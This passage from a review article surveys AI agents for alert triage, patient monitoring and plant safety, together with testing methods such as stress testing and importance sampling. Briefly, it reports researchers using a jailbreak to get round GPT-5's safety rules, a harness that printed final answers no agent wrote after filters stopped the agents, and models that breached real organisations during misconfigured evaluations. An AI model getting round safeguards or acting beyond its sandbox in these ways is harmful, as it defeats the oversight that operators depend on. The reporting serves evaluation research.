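Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid these mistakes. The system divides the work into four parts. The Strategist decides what to search for, and the Executor, ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches and records the results. The Executor distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed for technical reasons. The Strategist must then commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.

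Next, the Adversary looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict or for gaps that could change it. It has the verdict and the evidence but not the reasoning behind the verdict, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake in that reasoning. Finally, the Judge weighs both sides and either decides or sends the Strategist back for more evidence. The Judge can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was thorough enough that finding nothing justifies closing it.

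In one example, the Strategist proposed escalating an alert about seven email logins by one user within three minutes, because the timing looked automated. The Adversary pointed out that all seven had succeeded and came from a single address inside the company, and that email programs often reconnect like this. The Judge closed the alert.

AIDA, tested on the same 1,247 alerts with the same language model, missed only seven (3.1%) of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, more than any other design but barely more than the 18.0% that were part of the attack. Twelve of its 230 escalations were false alarms.

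The fall in misses seems to come from the Strategist rather than from the separate challenger and judge. The Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict on 31 alerts, all of them harmless ones that the Strategist had wanted to escalate, so the Strategist had already identified 218 of the 225 attack alerts by itself. The Adversary and the Judge cut the false alarms from 43 to 12. Every case ended in the first round, so the Judge never sent the Strategist back for more evidence.

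A smaller test on 300 alerts gave the same result. The Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system, and used less than a fifth as much text. But the full system had higher precision, 98% compared with 91%.

So the Strategist must have searched better than the five earlier designs. Only 10 of its 225 investigations of attack alerts included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the others. It also made about twice as many searches before proposing to close an alert as before proposing to escalate one. But no experiment shows which of its instructions produced this behaviour. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have helped it search that particular network.

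Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of scanning, in which the intruder tried long lists of web addresses or probed a WordPress site for weaknesses. Two detection rules, both about failed requests to a web server, produced 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A single line of code that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts without a false alarm, slightly better than AIDA. That code would do badly at a company where broken links often cause the same errors, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would work so well here. Still, its success means a high score on this sample mostly reflects whether an agent recognises web scanning.

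Only five attack alerts were of other kinds, and AIDA missed four of them. The missed alerts included one of the two in which the intruder was gaining administrator privileges, arguably the most dangerous stage. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, as Tsegai and colleagues say, but they are the closest examples of rare anomalies in the sample.

A second scenario was more varied and included password cracking and data theft. About 6% of its 337 alerts came from the attack, and AIDA caught about 19 out of 20 of those (95%), with a precision of 90.5%. The one it missed shows that a challenger cannot make up for a poor search. The Strategist had searched for a web address that the intruder tried only once, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the mistake.

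Both scenarios contained far more attacks than a normal working day. In the first, AIDA raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, if only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, then by Bayes' rule only about 8% of the alerts AIDA flagged would come from attacks, even with its high sensitivity. An analyst would still be much better off than with the raw alerts.

### When the agent has the evidence

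Agents do much better when somebody else has chosen the evidence. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave agents 135 network alerts, each with a file of recorded traffic, and asked whether each alert was a real attack or a false alarm. GPT-5 was right on 132, recognising 52 of the 55 real attacks and all 80 false alarms.

That is far better than GPT-4.1's result on ALERT-BENCH, but GPT-5 is a newer model, the attacks were different, and the agent did not have to work out where to look. A perfect record on 80 false alarms is also limited evidence. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.75%, which would mean a precision below 3% at one attack per 1,000 alerts. Some of the alerts also came from CIC-IDS2017, which has known labelling errors.

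The triage test is one half of a benchmark called SIABench, and the other half tests whether agents can reconstruct what an intruder did. Jajodia and colleagues took 25 incidents, with 229 questions in all, from websites that train security analysts. They rewrote the descriptions and questions to make it harder for a model to recall published answers. The agents could use the same sort of command-line tools that an analyst uses.

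Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 11 models, answered 82% of an incident's questions correctly on average, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five. Full solutions are expected to be much rarer than correct answers because each incident has about nine questions. With an independent 82% chance of success on each question, an agent would fully solve about four of the 25 incidents. Claude fully solved more because its mistakes tended to cluster. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious file from the recorded traffic will also get the later questions about that file wrong.

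The newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave up on fewer than 2% of the questions, while GPT-4o gave up on 26%, usually after four or five failed attempts. When the newer models failed, they mostly gave a wrong answer, which is harder for a supervisor to spot than a report that the agent is stuck.

The agents got some help from the questions. One was, "Is there any evidence of port scanning in the network traffic?" Jajodia and colleagues chose open wording to avoid revealing that a scan had taken place, but the agent still knew from the question what to look for, whereas an agent watching a real network has to work that out itself.

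In an industrial plant, an investigator needs to understand the equipment as well as the computers. One of the additional exercises, published on the training website after the models' training data ended, involved a compromised industrial control device. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered four of its ten questions. Both models are now old, and one exercise is weak evidence of how current agents would do.

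### Sentinel's 24 emergencies

The most encouraging results come from medicine. AnsibleHealth, an American company that monitors chronically ill patients at home, built an agent called Sentinel on Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it 21 tools, most of them for looking up medical records. For each reading of blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight, the agent chooses one of four levels: emergency, urgent, monitor, or not an issue. Kim and colleagues tested it on 500 past readings from 340 patients. The agent could use only information that was available when the patient took the reading.

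Three clinicians from a panel of six also rated each reading, and their majority rating counted as the correct answer. They reached a majority on 467 readings. Sentinel identified 23 of the 24 emergencies among these. It was less accurate on urgent readings, placing 45 of 80 in the right category.

How much can 24 cases prove? If p is the agent's true sensitivity, the chance of finding at least 23 out of 24 emergencies is

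p²⁴ + 24p²³(1 − p)

If Sentinel detects each emergency with probability p, its chance of finding at least 23 of 24 is 2.5% when p is 0.789, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. At the upper end, the chance of missing at least one, 1 − p²⁴, is 2.5%, which gives p = 0.999. The sensitivity of 95.8% is therefore compatible with missing anywhere from one emergency in 1,000 to about one in five. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, Sentinel would need to find about 300 emergencies in a row. At the rate emergencies occurred in this study, that would take around 5,800 readings, each judged by clinicians.

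The interval accounts only for chance, and the correct answers were also uncertain. All three clinicians agreed on only 43% of the readings, and any two of them gave the same rating about 60% of the time. The study's 11 authors are all affiliated with AnsibleHealth, and six of them made up the clinician panel. They rated the readings without seeing the agent's verdicts, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't replace an independent test.

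Kim and colleagues also report that Sentinel detected emergencies better than any individual clinician. Judged against the other two clinicians' ratings, it found 39 out of 40, while the six clinicians together found 60%. But many of those 40 are the same emergencies, counted again for different clinicians. The clinicians also worked from prepared summaries and typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on a reading, compared with a minute and a half for the agent. They might have looked further on a ward or in a clinic.

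The majority confirmed 23 of the 56 readings that Sentinel rated as emergencies, a precision of 41%. To check whether the remaining alarms were false, two doctors re-examined the 17 readings that the agent had rated at least two levels higher than the majority. After discussion they agreed fully with the agent on 11 and thought the other six deserved a higher rating than the majority had given, though not as high as the agent's. However, they had read the agent's full reasoning first, so persuasion may explain some of this agreement.

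Simple threshold rules flagged all 24 emergencies as urgent, the highest level they reached for these readings. Of the 104 emergency and urgent readings, the rules caught 102 and the agent 92, but the rules also raised 148 false alarms, compared with the agent's 52. In this study, the agent's use of context cut false alarms by almost two-thirds but also made it miss more of the readings that needed attention. A third system compared each reading with the patient's own last 30 days and caught only 19 of the 104, because chronically abnormal values had become part of its baseline. An adaptive detector can overlook a fouling heat exchanger for the same reason.

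The agent's ratings also varied between runs. When Kim and colleagues ran it five times on each of 100 readings, it gave the same rating all five times for 83 of them. A company could run it several times and act on the highest rating, but this would produce more false alarms.

The study used old readings and did not affect the patients' care, so nobody knows whether Sentinel's alarms would prevent deaths or hospital stays. Emergencies were also fairly common, at about 5% of the readings, and most were probably kinds that doctors see often. Language models are trained on a lot of text about dangerously high blood pressure, so a failure that no textbook describes would be a harder test.

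Unlike agents that only triage alerts, Sentinel has the advantage of examining every reading. This costs $0.34 per reading, which is affordable for a company whose patients send a few readings a day but not for a computer network. At AIDA's cost of about $0.11 per alert, investigating a million log records a day would cost around $109,000 daily. A network agent has to rely on a cheaper detector to select its cases, so it will not investigate an attack that raises no alert.

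### Why agents overlook what they have

Tsegai and colleagues attribute misses to incomplete searches, and AIDA's results partly support this. But only 211 of the 602 misses by the five original designs, about a third, came after an investigation that found no records. In the other 391, the agent closed the alert despite having retrieved at least one record, though some of those records may have been irrelevant.

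It is also unclear whether an agent needs to search more before closing a case than before escalating one, as AIDA did. Sentinel did the opposite, averaging 8.7 tool calls for readings it considered harmless and 14.2 for emergencies. However, it checked the patient's basic details, diagnoses, medicines, hospital visits and past readings every time. A fixed set of checks may matter more than the total number of searches. This is only a guess, because the two agents used different models on very different problems, but it would be easy to test by giving a network agent a checklist.

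Engländer and colleagues propose that agents use their surroundings to fetch information they already expect to need, and seldom change their plans because of what they find. This explanation fits the 41 failed runs in which an agent's input contained evidence contradicting the error and no agent mentioned it. It fits less well with the 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. Those agents had noticed the problem, but nothing required them to act on it.

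An independent judge might help in such cases. Wang and colleagues estimate that a judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of their 95 failed runs, more than any other safeguard they considered. They based this estimate on reading the records and did not rerun the agents with a judge. AIDA included a judge, which prevented false alarms but no misses. A judge can only work with evidence that somebody has retrieved, which limits how much it can help when the search is incomplete.

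Weak models are another possible cause, and better ones will probably remove some of these failures. On SIABench, GPT-5 answered 81% of an incident's questions on average and GPT-4o 58%. The five designs that did so badly on ALERT-BENCH all used a model that is now well over a year old. However, a model's size is a poor guide to its performance. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with other models, one with 9 billion parameters matched GPT-4.1, while models with 70 billion and 120 billion did much worse. More reasoning may not always help either, since it made no difference to how often gpt-oss-120b used the solution in the app tasks.

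Alarm fatigue can't be the reason, because each ALERT-BENCH investigation began with a single alert, so the agent hadn't already seen a long run of false alarms. An agent that remembers its earlier cases might behave differently, since closing 10,000 harmless alerts in a row could reasonably make it more inclined to close the next one. Researchers could test this by presenting the same attack after 10 harmless alerts and after 10,000.

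Finally, some agents fail because something interrupts them. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Security work may be especially prone to such interruptions because it involves malicious code and stolen passwords. Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules, to get GPT-5 to complete all of their incidents. If a filter stops an agent mid-investigation, the surrounding software should escalate the alert, because marking it closed would hide that nobody had finished checking it.

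## How can an agent practise on dangerous events safely?

An agent that overlooks evidence might improve with practice, as pilots do by rehearsing engine failures. Reinforcement learning offers a kind of practice through trial and error, but the agent has to make mistakes to learn and needs a great many attempts. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used 10 million training steps to teach an agent to find weaknesses in a ship's collision-avoidance system, a process few shipowners would allow on a real ship.

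A live system also provides too few emergencies. If a coolant pump fails once in ten years, the agent gets only one attempt in that time, and a wrong response could destroy the reactor. Trying random actions on quiet days would create new hazards. Doctors cannot let software give a patient an arbitrary dose to see what happens, and an agent that learned to contain attacks by trial and error on a hospital network would eventually cut off the ward monitors.

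### Simulators, digital twins and fault injection

An agent can practise in a simulator, where an explosion does no physical harm. A simulation that engineers keep matched to one particular plant, for instance by updating it from the plant's sensors, is called a digital twin. Engineers can use either for *fault injection*, which means causing a fault on purpose and observing the response. They can jam a simulated valve, restart the run, and then jam the same valve ten seconds later in the run while a thermometer also sticks on one reading, a combination that a real plant might never produce.

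Combinations matter because failures can arise from interactions between parts that each work correctly, as Sitorus and colleagues point out. They linked separate models of a ship's systems so that the models exchanged inputs and outputs at set times. A manufacturer can supply its model as a sealed file, which keeps the design secret but also hides part of the system's state from testers.

A capable agent can hide a fault by working around it. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) describes tests in which engineers injected server faults while an AI agent, DragonCrawl, tried to complete ordinary tasks in a mobile app. It completed at least 99% of them in every fault scenario, and 99.3% without faults. The paper warns that such an adaptable agent may find unintended workarounds that mask real weaknesses, so engineers need to check how it completed the tasks as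 well as whether it did.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

A simulator is most likely to be wrong about emergencies, because engineers adjust it to match records that contain few or none. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) combines two models in its digital twin of a chemical reactor. Equations for the balance of mass and heat predict the reactor's behaviour, and a neural network learns to correct these predictions to match the plant's readings. The correction should help in conditions like those in the records, but in a runaway reaction the network has to extrapolate beyond them.

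The equations can be wrong there too. The rate of a chemical reaction rises steeply with the absolute temperature T, in proportion to e^(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy and R is a constant. Suppose a reactor has always run at 77 °C, and the model gives the right rate at that temperature but its E is 10% too low. If the true rate rises 23-fold between 77 and 127 °C, the model predicts a rise of only 17-fold. At 127 °C it underestimates the reaction's heat by about 27%, and nobody could detect the error from records of normal operation.

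An agent trained in this simulator could learn to wait too long before increasing the cooling. It may also exploit errors in the simulator, because it repeats whatever earns reward and cannot tell accurate physics from a programming mistake. If the simulated standby pump always delivers water as soon as it starts, the agent learns that starting the pump ends the emergency. It has no reason to check the temperature afterwards, which is how the cooling agent in the earlier example failed.

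A common remedy for simulator errors is to vary, from run to run, properties such as heat capacities, sensor delays and the chance that a valve sticks, so that the agent cannot rely on any one set of errors. This protects only against errors in the properties that the designers thought to vary.

Engineers can also compare simulated results with a few real ones. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that failures found in a simulator often do not occur in the real system. Their method runs many simulated tests and a few real ones, and uses the real results to correct the simulator's estimate of risk. It then chooses further real tests where failures seem likely and differ from those already found. This reduces the number of real tests but does not eliminate them, so a reactor's owner would still need somewhere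 safe to run them, such as a small test rig.

### Making rare conditions common

Practising in a simulator is safe, but dangerous events are still rare there. If a failure occurs in one run in a million, estimating its probability to within 10% takes about 100 million ordinary runs, by the formula given earlier for simulated failures. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for the change.

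Write p(x) for the real probability of a set of conditions x, and q(x) for its probability in the altered simulation. Each failure counts with a weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated failure probability from N runs is

(1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the condition for this estimate to be *unbiased*, or correct on average. The altered simulation must give some chance to every x that can really occur and leads to failure.

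As an idealised example, suppose a blocked coolant line occurs in one run in a million and always causes the failure, which has no other cause. Engineers alter the simulation so that the line is blocked in 10% of runs, and give each failure a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, to correct for the change. If a share r of runs fail and all failures have the same weight, a relative error of ε requires (1 − r)/(r·ε²) runs. With r and ε both at 0.1, that is 900 runs, compared with 100 million in the unaltered simulation. About 90 of the 900 runs fail, so the estimated failure rate is 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million, which matches the true rate.

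The method needs so few runs because the engineers already know what causes the failure. Suppose a software error that nobody has thought of causes failures just as often. The true failure rate is then two in a million, but 900 runs have less than a 0.1% chance of including the software error, so the estimate will almost always be about half the true rate. If the error does turn up, that run has a weight of about 1.1 and the estimate jumps to roughly one in 800. The estimate is still correct on average, but that is of little use to engineers who make it only once.

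An agent can practise on the same altered runs, in which a line is blocked once in ten runs instead of once in a million. But unless its training also applies the weights that correct for this difference, it may learn to treat every small dip in flow as a blockage.

### Searching for the likeliest accident

*Adaptive stress testing* can find causes of failure that nobody has listed. A second agent, the tester, controls the surroundings, such as the wind or other vehicles, and learns to make the system fail. Almost any system will fail if the surroundings are hostile enough, for example if an oncoming car swerves at the last moment, so the tester looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

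*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) builds this aim into the tester's reward. At each step, the tester receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of its chosen disturbance x in the current state s. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a higher total means a more likely sequence of disturbances. The tester receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise, it loses more points the further the run was from failure, measured, for example, by the distance between two aircraft at their closest.

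Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled software, so the tester had no access to their internal state. The tester could only choose the random seeds that determined how the simulated pilots flew. Lee and colleagues counted it as a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

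The tester produced a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time as the tester. Some of the three-aircraft failures came from a rule for coordinating aircraft in pairs. The system told all three to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

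The 18% figure does not measure how dangerous ACAS X is, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the tester had 2,000 attempts at each. In almost six million simulated encounters without such a search, a later prototype allowed a near-collision in about 1.7 out of 10,000. Some of the failures the tester found also required sudden manoeuvres that, according to Lee and colleagues, pilots would make even less often than the model predicted. The tester may also have missed failures in the 82 encounters where it found none.

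Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, to find encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS failed. A company could use the same comparison to find what a software update has made worse.

Researchers have since used the method on other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a tester based on deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than the original search method, and that these failures were more likely to occur. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used the method on flight software in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. It found more failures than other methods did, and these were also more likely to occur.

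Sitorus and colleagues trained a tester to control two other ships, each of which could change course up to five times. It caused a collision with the ship under test in 68 of the 100 traffic situations used in training. A version with no memory of earlier observations caused collisions in 58, so memory may help when part of the system's state is hidden, though a gap of ten could be partly luck. The tester was rewarded for smooth courses but also for steering the two ships towards an interception, so the collisions show that the avoidance system can fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary traffic.

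Corso and colleagues point out that a search for the most likely failure may keep finding one kind and miss the others. An agent that practised only on the failures found this way might become good at handling only that kind of emergency.

### Learning from the moments that matter

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learned adversary with importance sampling to measure how often a self-driving car will crash. Their simulated drivers behave normally most of the time. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability q set by a neural network. Both q and the move's probability in normal driving, p, are known, so the software can weight each crash by p/q.

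Training the network is hard because very few moments of driving contain useful information about crashes, a problem called the curse of rarity. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes the moments that could not lead to a crash within about a second and joins the rest together. In one simulated crash, a car cut in front of the test car and forced it to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and caused the collision. The method removes the 28 uneventful time steps between the two moves, so the network can connect the first move more directly with the crash.

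In a preliminary experiment, Feng and colleagues rewarded the network simply for causing crashes. The dense method discarded 99.3% of the time steps and learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning used all the data and made no progress.

The main experiment measured the crash rate of a simulated car over 400 metres of two-lane highway. In normal traffic, the car crashed about once in six million drives. Measuring this rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in normal traffic, but an average of 91,000 in the learned traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. After weighting, the results from the learned traffic matched those from normal traffic in crash rate, within the precision of the experiment, and in the types and severity of crashes.

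Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the learned traffic, but the number of drives needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted ones can shift the estimate. With equal weights, about 9,300 drives would have been enough.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, on two test tracks. They fed simulated traffic to the car's computer, so the car could crash into simulated vehicles without hitting anything real. The estimates reached the 30% target after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Normal traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each. But with so few drives, an estimate can look settled before a rare, heavily weighted kind of crash has occurred, just as it could before the software error occurs in the coolant example. Another training method that Feng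 and colleagues tried did underestimate the crash rate.

These rates cover only what the simulation varied, mainly traffic and road layout. Feng and colleagues did not vary the weather, for instance. Their method trained the surrounding traffic, not the car. They suggest that the near misses it generates could speed up the training of self-driving cars, but they left that for later work.

*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea to predict failures from a system's current state. The software first filters out the obviously safe states and trains a classifier on the rest, then refines the classifier using only runs that ended in failure. The paper reports better precision and sensitivity than older methods on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and making a robot walk, where harmless examples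 outnumbered failures by more than 10,000 to one. Both tasks are far simpler than monitoring an industrial plant or a patient. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) reports that adaptively chosen tests found more failures than random ones, with a limit of 150,000 tests.

### Learning treatment from records

Nobody has a simulator of a critically ill patient as reliable as those for driving, so some medical researchers train agents on records of past treatment. The best-known example is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018. It learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions with sepsis how to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The software sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and chose one of 25 combinations of doses every four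 hours, and its reward depended on whether the patient survived. In a second set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the software would have recommended.

This does not show that following its advice would save lives. Doctors may depart from the usual dose because a patient is deteriorating in ways the record does not capture. Even a rule of never giving drugs might pass the same test, because doctors tend to give the least ill patients the least medication.

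Researchers can also use importance sampling to estimate how an untried policy would perform. Here q represents the doctors' past decisions and p represents the new policy, so a patient's outcome counts for more if the policy would probably have made the same decisions. If the policy always recommends one combination of doses, only patients who received exactly those doses count.

Few patients' treatment will match the recommendations for long. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour decisions. If doctors choose the recommended combination 70% of the time, independently at each decision, treatment will match throughout for 0.7¹⁸ of patients, or about 0.16%, which is about 28 out of 17,000. If doctors choose it half the time, the expected number is less than one. If they never gave the recommended treatment to patients in a certain condition, q is zero and no weighting can supply the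 missing outcomes. This is most likely when the condition is rare or the recommendation differs sharply from current practice.

In 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's suggestions for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, published the same year by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, warns that records may omit factors that influenced treatment and that few patients may provide evidence about a new policy. Three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write the guidelines. Keeping a policy close to what doctors already do makes it easier to evaluate, but leaves less room to improve on their decisions.

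### Limits on harm and shields

Another approach is to restrict what the agent may do while it learns. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit d:

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at time t, and E is the average over many runs. The cost might be the number of minutes a reactor spends above 130 °C. A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty of λ times the cost from the reward, and to raise λ whenever the agent exceeds the limit. The agent may therefore have to break the limit many times before it learns to stay within it, so engineers would still want early training to happen in a simulator.

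A limit on average overheating time can also permit a disaster. An average of one minute a month allows one 20-hour excursion per century, which a reactor might not survive. And if the reactor never overheats during training, the measured overheating time is zero and the agent learns nothing from the constraint about how to respond.

A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), building the shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. For example, if a tank overflows at 100 litres and can gain at most 5 litres between decisions, the shield closes the inlet whenever the level is above 95. The agent can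 otherwise experiment freely, even during training.

The shield works equally well whether the tank is filling because of a clumsy agent or a fault upstream. But it works only if somebody has identified overflow as a hazard, the sensor reports the true level, 5 litres really is the maximum, and the inlet closes on command. If the sensor freezes at 60 litres, the shield will allow every action until the tank overflows. ACAS X's rule for coordinating aircraft in pairs had a similar weakness, because it could fail when a third aircraft arrived.

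A shield also needs a safe action to substitute for the dangerous one. Closing an inlet is usually safe, but there may be no safe option for a patient in septic shock. Even in a plant, closing an inlet to prevent one hazard can cause another if the inlet was supplying a reactor with coolant.

### Training against an attacker

Practice against a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date because intruders adapt. Malikussaid and Sutiyo trained an attacker and a defender against each other, using the Tennessee Eastman simulator and the SWaT water-treatment plant as test systems. The attacker earns reward for pushing the process away from safe operation and loses reward as the defender's anomaly score rises. The defender combines three detectors, including an autoencoder and an isolation forest. In each round it trains on the attacker's latest methods, mixed with normal data and older attacks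 so that it can still recognise the older attacks.

On attacks that the attacker had discovered in the Tennessee Eastman simulator, this training raised the F1 score from 0.65 to 0.89 and cut the detection delay from more than 20 minutes to three and a half. The 0.65 baseline used the same three detectors without the training, so combining them does not explain the gain.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo acknowledge that a defender would be expected to improve on attacks like those it trained on. They reply that they are testing a process for finding and fixing weaknesses, not a finished detector. That aim is reasonable, but a plant's owner needs to know how the detector handles attacks from somebody else. Their result for a replay attack, which substitutes old readings for live ones, is more informative. The defender's F1 score rose from 0.73 to 0.93, although the attacker it trained against could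 only change valve and pump settings, not falsify readings. However, some of the defender's other training examples contained altered readings, so the replay attack may have been partly familiar. A stronger test would use attacks that an independent team designed after the training had finished.

The simulator's mistakes also affect what the attacker learns. Malikussaid and Sutiyo note that it may discover attacks that would not work on a real plant. It could also miss an attack that depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as an engineer's laptop or a maintenance schedule.

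A program that discovers attacks on chemical plants is itself dangerous. Malikussaid and Sutiyo want developers to confine it to simulations that cannot connect to working networks, restrict who can use it, and treat the attacks it finds as sensitive. Confinement can fail. In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations.

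Attack data present a similar problem even when no program is running, because the detail that defenders at other plants need to train their detectors could also help an intruder repeat the attack. Many plants still use communication protocols that do not check who sent a command, and replacing them can take years, so an attack may keep working long after it is published. Plants could share trained detectors instead of the data, but an intruder who obtained a detector could practise against it until an attack raised no alarm.

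## Can people understand and check what the agent reports?

When an agent escalates a case, somebody has to decide what to do, often within minutes. They need to know what changed, what probably caused it, how sure the agent is and what to check next. These invented alarms include all four.

| | Plant operator | Clinician | Security analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Reactor 4 °C above forecast for six minutes | Breathing rate up from 16 to 26 since noon | Account copied 9,000 files overnight, usually opens 40 a day |
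| Probable cause | Restricted coolant flow | Infection, perhaps from a catheter | Stolen password |
| Confidence | 70%, could also be a faulty thermometer | 25% chance of sepsis within 12 hours | 60%, could also be an unannounced backup |
| What to check next | The flow gauge on the coolant line | The patient, then blood lactate | Phone the employee, since an intruder may be reading the email |

Real alarms often lack most of this. For *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. Some complained of false alarms that sent them on "wild goose chases", and some said alerts had too little context to trace a cause.

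What changed is the easiest of the four to report, because it is in the records. The probable cause is much harder, because a detector built from normal data has learned what normal readings look like but not what causes abnormal ones.

### Three ways to assign blame

*Attribution* means estimating how much each input contributed to a detector's alarm. The simplest method ranks the sensors by their reconstruction error or, if the detector forecasts the next reading, by their forecast error.

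*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Write v(S) for the anomaly score when only the sensors in the set S have their observed values and the others are at their averages. With d sensors, the share of sensor j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. This is the same as switching the sensors to their observed values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score rises when sensor j's turn comes.

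The leaking pump in the earlier example, at 63 °C and 4.7 bar, has a squared Gaussian distance of 36. With only the temperature or only the pressure at its observed value, the squared distance is 9.3. Whichever sensor is added first gets 9.3 and the other gets the remaining 26.7, so each averages 18 over the two orders. This equal split describes the detector fairly, because only the combination was unusual, but it doesn't tell the maintenance crew whether to look for a leak or a heating fault. The SWaT water-treatment plant has 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as valves and pumps that carry out commands), which form more than two quadrillion sets, so software such as SHAP estimates the values from a sample of those sets.

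A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change to the readings that would have prevented the alarm. The pump was at 63 °C and 4.7 bar, and there would have been no alarm if the pressure alone had been 5.3 bar or the temperature alone had been 57 °C. Again, the readings give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

### When the largest error is downstream

Suppose debris partly blocks a reactor's coolant line. The flow falls a little, the water in the cooling jacket warms, and heat builds up in the reactor. The detector measures each forecast error in standard deviations, squares it, and raises an alarm when the sum of the squares exceeds 20.

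| Sensor | Error | Squared error, also the Shapley value | Score if this reading were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow | 2 | 4 | 45 |
| Jacket temperature | 3 | 9 | 40 |
| Reactor temperature | 6 | 36 | 13 |

The total is 49, and all three methods attribute the alarm to the reactor temperature. It has the largest error and, because each sensor's contribution to this score doesn't depend on the other readings, also the largest Shapley value. It is also the only reading that would have prevented the alarm if it had been normal. All three methods rank the coolant flow last, although the fault is there.

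The methods describe the detector correctly, but they do so by changing one number in its input while keeping the others fixed. No repair can do that, since clearing the coolant line, for example, would return all three readings to normal. An agent that treated the top-ranked sensor as the cause might order a new thermometer instead of having the line cleared.

Looking at the order of events could help, since the flow changed first. But the score was only 4 then, so the detector had not yet raised an alarm.

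### Tests on attacks with known causes

Fung and colleagues measured how often attribution methods identify the right component. They tested five detectors and several attribution methods on manipulations of sensors and actuators, 67 from two real water systems (SWaT and a water-distribution testbed called WADI) and 89 from the Tennessee Eastman simulator. They knew which component had been manipulated in each case.

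Ranking components by raw error at the moment of the alarm put the manipulated one first in only 8% to 39% of detected attacks, depending on the detector, and in the top ten in 35% to 72%. An earlier study reported success on eight of ten SWaT attacks but left out most of the attacks in the dataset.

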